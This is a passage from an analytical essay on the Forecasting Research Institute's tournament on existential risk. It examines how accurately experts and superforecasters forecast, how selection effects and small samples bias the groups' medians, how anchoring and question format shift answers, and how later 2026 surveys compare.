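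Other evidence also suggests that the experts' AI forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters', though both groups guessed too low. Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and domain experts expected $65 million. Karger thought in September 2024 that both figures would prove too low. In an earlier experiment, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both groups had considered results as high as the actual ones very unlikely.

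The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast change in their own field, which would explain why they came closer on AI and missed by more on climate. If so, the experts' better AI forecasts might be partly due to optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

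Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no separate score for the general existential-risk experts, but if they were among the groups compared, they were within 0.18 standard deviations of the most accurate group. Members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

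Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which suits both algorithms. This also makes the questions a poor test of forecasts about extinction caused by AI, because an algorithm that always predicts no change will score well every year until something unprecedented happens. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This supports using group medians, but taking the median helps both groups.

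#### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk

FRI also divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting high reciprocal scorers. If their low estimates came from greater general accuracy, one would expect participants who were accurate on the resolved questions to give lower estimates too, but the results did not show this pattern.

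The test had little power to separate the high and low estimates, so the lack of correlation doesn't show that they are equally credible. When Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, he found few short-run questions on which their medians differed much. Questions that both groups answered similarly can't show which group is right about 2100.

Karger and colleagues found that participants who were highly concerned about AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and took this as support for their view that participants had looked for confirming evidence. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gave an explanation that doesn't involve bias. An exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start, so someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after decades of growth has no reason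 to make an unusual forecast for 2024.

### What faster progress implies about extinction

The benchmark results weaken one argument for low estimates, that AI powerful enough to be dangerous will take a long time to arrive. Progress has continued since, and by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on METR's benchmark for software tasks that take a human expert just over three hours.

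However, slow progress was only a small part of the superforecasters' case. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the tournament defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, only 14 years after the AI experts' 2046. The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A superforecaster who accepted the AI experts' date could still expect society to absorb advanced AI gradually. Even when superforecasters were told to assume AGI by 2070, in a survey after the tournament, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%.

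Superforecasters have since revised their views of AI's capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Over the previous nine months, the superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. The panel is not the XPT sample and its definition of AGI is different, but its superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than its experts do, so AGI dates can hardly explain any gap that remains in extinction forecasts.

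The AI experts' better benchmark forecasts do not validate their 3% extinction forecast either. Getting from rapid progress to extinction also requires assuming that people lose control of AI and that it then kills almost everyone, and a score on a mathematics test is not evidence for either assumption. The results should make people who relied on slow progress raise their estimates, by an amount that depends on how much they relied on it, but they give no particular reason to stop at 3%.

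### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, that would be substantial evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, because they thought it nine times as likely. If he hasn't, that would barely favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a 99% chance against the experts' 91%. The result also depends on Bostrom's judgement of what counts as AGI.

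Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in OECD countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. The Forecasting Research Institute will also be able to score forecasts about global temperature, clean energy, deaths in public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. It plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. The questions about employment and output may help more than further benchmarks, because the two groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about how much it would change the world.

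## Selection effects and small samples

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI chose its 80 experts from about 500 who volunteered. He called them a "convenience sample" and did not claim that they represented experts in general. The volunteers may have been more worried about AI than other experts. Even if they weren't, a sample of 15 or 30 people gives only a rough estimate of the population's median.

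### How people joined and left the tournament

FRI asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000. An AI researcher who thinks talk of human extinction is silly has little reason to accept those terms. People interested in the subject were also more likely to hear about the tournament, because FRI advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked its professional contacts to share the invitation.

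About 42% of the experts (roughly 34 of 80) had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only 15 of the 80 were general x-risk experts, so at least about 19 of those who had attended were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate.

The most direct way to test whether links to effective altruism affected the AI experts' forecasts would be to compare those who had attended a meetup with those who had not, although each group would contain only about 15 people. Forecasts about nuclear war provide some indirect evidence. The best-known estimate among effective altruists is Ord's, which is a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction alone at 0.55%, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out, so they were evidently not repeating Ord's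 estimate. But there were only 12 of them, and they may have had weaker links to effective altruism than the AI experts did.

Many more experts than superforecasters left before the end. A reader of the announcement gave the dropout rates as 51% and 19% respectively. The final medians still include forecasts from most of the people who left, since 29 of the 32 AI experts have a forecast for extinction by 2100. Karger thought dropout had done little harm to these medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds and those who left probably wouldn't have either, but he considered it a big problem for measuring the effect of the debate.

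The reader who gave the dropout rates took them as a sign that joining was a stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already forecasts as a hobby. The experts who joined might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. This explanation is speculative, but FRI could test it with a personality questionnaire. FRI could also recruit university staff who work on unrelated subjects and see whether those who agree to spend months debating existential risks give high estimates too.

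### Whether existential-risk experts start out worried

Selection is probably strongest among the general x-risk experts. People who study human extinction usually took the risk seriously beforehand, and anyone who later decides that it is negligible has a good reason to leave. A survey of the field would therefore find high estimates even if the true risk were low. By contrast, people go into AI research because they like the work or because it pays well, and many people who study nuclear weapons come from the armed forces or diplomacy.

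Someone could accept the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk from AI and still choose a career studying it, because 0.38% of eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths. Career choice therefore easily explains why few people in the field put the risk at one in a billion, but it is less clear why it would fill the field with people who put it at 10%.

The experts can also reply that studying the risk made them worried. Lung specialists worry about smoking more than most people do, and few people would call them biased for it. To separate this explanation from selection, researchers would have to record people's estimates when they enter the field and again years later, including the estimates of those who left.

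FRI's results give little support to the idea that sceptics become more worried as they learn more about AI risk. Over four months of contact with the experts, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up barely changed their estimates either, but the 80 hours they typically spent is short compared with an expert's career, and FRI had picked them partly because their estimates were low.

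Superforecasters earned that title on short-run questions, where expecting little change is usually right, so their selection may favour people who are slow to believe in upheavals of any kind. Selection also affects the experts, because a machine-learning researcher who finds the arguments for AI risk weak will seldom spend months studying them. The gap between the groups could therefore combine an upward bias among the experts with a downward bias among the superforecasters, in which case relying on either group alone would not avoid bias.

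### How precisely the groups fix a median

Suppose for the moment that each group is a random sample from a larger population. Each person then has an even chance of giving an answer below the population's median. In a group of 15, the fourth-lowest answer is above that median only if three or fewer answers are below it. This is as likely as getting three or fewer heads in 15 coin tosses, which has a probability of 1.8%. The fourth-highest answer is below the median with the same probability. The range from the fourth-lowest to the fourth-highest answer therefore contains the population's median about 96% of the time.

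For *n* answers, the range from the *r*-th lowest to the *r*-th highest contains the population's median with probability

1 − 2 · P(Bin(*n*, ½) ≤ *r* − 1),

where Bin(*n*, ½) is the number of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin. The method makes no assumption about how the answers are distributed, which suits forecasts as scattered as these.

| Group | Answers | Position of the median | Range | Probability that the range contains the population's median |
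|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| General x-risk experts | 15 | 8th | 4th to 12th | 96% |
| AI experts | 29 | 15th | 9th to 21st | 98% |
| Superforecasters | 88 | between 44th and 45th | 35th to 54th | 96% |

For the general x-risk experts, the range takes in nine of the 15 answers.

For example, two of the AI experts' 29 forecasts for extinction by 2100 were orders of magnitude below the rest. The other 27 were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.1% to near certainty. If they were spaced exactly evenly, each would be about 1.3 times the one below it, and the median of all 29 would be 2.4%, close to the actual 3%. The 9th-lowest of the 29 would be about 0.5% and the 21st about 12%.

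#### The gap between AI experts and superforecasters

On this approximation, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% lies just below the AI experts' range. The superforecasters' median is less uncertain, because there were 88 of them. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of FRI's 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters was only about twice the lower end. An interval with the same ratio around 0.38% would run from roughly 0.27% to 0.54%, just reaching the AI experts' range. The two population medians could be equal only if the AI experts' sample median were about as far too high as chance normally allows, and the superforecasters' about as far too low. That is unlikely, so the gap is probably not due to sampling chance.

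The size of the gap is much less certain. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is treated as exact, the AI experts' range is consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.3 to 31. The eightfold gap between the observed medians is a reasonable central guess, but a sample of 29 people is too small to justify a figure as precise as 7.9.

#### The gap between the two groups of experts

The difference between the general x-risk experts and the AI experts is much less certain. A general x-risk median of 9%, three times the AI experts' figure, would still fall within the AI experts' range. The general experts' answers for 2100 varied the least of any group's, spanning one or two orders of magnitude. But if 15 answers are spread evenly across that span on a log scale, the 12th-lowest is about 4 to 14 times the 4th-lowest.

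The result also depends on how FRI's analysts classified people. An AI safety researcher could reasonably belong to either group. If the analysts had moved three AI experts with above-median forecasts into the general group, the AI experts' median would have fallen from 3% to about 2%.

For the same reason, the AI experts' median could move a lot during the tournament without many people changing their minds. It began at 6%, according to Karger, and ended at 3%. With answers spaced as above, moving the median by two or three places halves it. Karger said the narrowing of the gap with the superforecasters was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but he put little weight on this. The test treats the forecasts as independent, but the participants had talked to each other and read the same news.

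Outside reviewers wanted more of this kind of analysis. The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, released two reviews of FRI's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. It later used an AI model to compare the report with the peer-reviewed version by Karger and colleagues. According to this comparison, some changes seemed to reflect the reviewers' comments, but the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including further statistical measures and inference.

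#### What the intervals leave out

None of these intervals corrects for selection. Suppose a tenth of all AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 10% and the rest put it at 0.5%, so the true median is 0.5%. If the worried researchers are ten times as likely to volunteer, they make up 53% of the volunteers, and the median volunteer says 10%. Recruiting thousands more people in the same way would narrow the interval around 10%.

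Karger said he would have preferred to start with a defined population and sample from it, as in the surveys run by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, which begin with a list of published AI researchers. Only 17% of those invited to the 2022 survey replied, so it has a selection problem too. But its median was 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. That question is broader than the tournament's and has no deadline, so a group with similar views would probably give an answer somewhat above 3%. The result is modest evidence that the views of FRI's AI experts did not differ greatly from those of their profession.

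### The spread of answers within groups

The superforecasters' estimates differed from each other far more than their median differed from any other group's. Their highest estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate.

Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that seven of the 163 participants who answered the question gave a probability of exactly zero, and that six of the seven were superforecasters. Taken literally, a forecast of zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, but Grilo supposes they meant that the risk was astronomically low. The other 156 forecasts ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th, with Grilo's annual figures converted to the whole period.

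When forecasts vary this widely, the combined estimate depends heavily on the method used to combine them. Grilo's mean for the annual risk is 22 times the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the forecasts and so gives very small numbers much more influence. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Grilo had to leave the zeros out. The median can include them because it stays the same whether a low answer is zero or one in a million.

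This also explains how the confidence interval for the superforecasters' median can be narrow even though their answers span 11 orders of magnitude. The interval depends only on how closely the answers cluster around the middle, and they cluster more tightly because many people round their forecasts to familiar figures. A narrow interval means that FRI has located the middle of the group's opinion fairly well, not that the members agree or that any of them is confident.

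#### Complaints about effort and classification

Some participants thought many answers were careless. One remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, though the probability by 2050 must be at least as high. He or she also remembered another forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. Another participant, who had no forecasting record, believed FRI had counted him as a superforecaster. He said that only about a third of his team took part in the discussion, and that one member thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world.

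Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, agreed that the quality varied. Some were excellent, and others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He found both kinds in every group. But he thought the tournament had drawn more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any other study of these risks.

A few careless or misclassified people would have had little effect on the superforecasters' median. Suppose ten of the 88 were careless or misclassified and gave the ten lowest answers. Removing them would move the median up five places, to between the 49th and 50th of the original answers, which is still inside the range in the table. A few such people would matter much more among the 15 general x-risk experts.

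### Earlier estimates and the odds experiment

FRI gave participants background material that included seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. These numbers may have influenced the AI experts, whose median began at 6%, because people often stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. The superforecasters read the same material but their median began at 0.5%, so anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected the experts much more. It may have, since superforecasters practise questioning the numbers that others give them, but nobody has tested this here.

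Anchoring may also have lowered some estimates. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others took the 10% in the background material as the pessimists' position and did not want to sound more extreme.

FRI's experiment with the public shows how much the form of a question can change the answers. The 912 respondents, all college graduates, first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, FRI showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

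The follow-up both changed the answer format and added the examples, so it's unclear which mattered more. Results from a later version suggest it was the examples. When FRI removed the least likely ones, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been using it to mean "very unlikely" rather than to state a probability. People who answer in percentages may do the same with a higher number. Karger mentioned an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

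As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Both groups gave very small probabilities elsewhere in the tournament without help, so an AI expert who answered 3% for 2100 probably meant something much larger than one in a million. But changing the format could shift the medians several-fold, and if it lowered the experts' answers more than the superforecasters', the gap between the groups would shrink.

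### Two surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a similar question of a larger, separately recruited group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The question was about AI catastrophe, with a definition close to the tournament's. But the published medians are conditional on either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

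| Median forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI experts in the XPT, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts in the 2026 panel, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in the 2026 panel, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters in the XPT, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Without assuming either scenario, the newer panel would probably have given a forecast for 2100 between 2% and 10%. The XPT's AI experts gave 12%, higher than the newer panel's forecast even under rapid progress. This difference would be expected if the tournament had attracted unusually worried experts, but it could also reflect events between 2022 and 2026, or chance, since a group of 30 could easily give 12% when the population's median was 8%. The survey asked about catastrophe, so it provides little evidence about the gap on extinction.

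The 2026 survey also suggests that superforecasters do not dismiss danger from AI. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert.

In February 2026, before an invitation-only summit for leaders in the field of existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer, 5%, was higher than the XPT AI experts' median of 3% for extinction caused by AI.

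Some of that difference comes from the question, which covered every cause and included outcomes in which most people survive. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Who was invited also matters. One critic of the survey said that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, which the critic estimated represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. With 59 answers, sampling error is a minor problem, because the range from the 22nd-lowest to the 38th-lowest answer contains the population's median about 96% of the time and lies well inside the 14% to 50% band. But that population consists of people whom the organisers would invite and who would agree to publish their answers, and its median could be far from that of AI experts in general.
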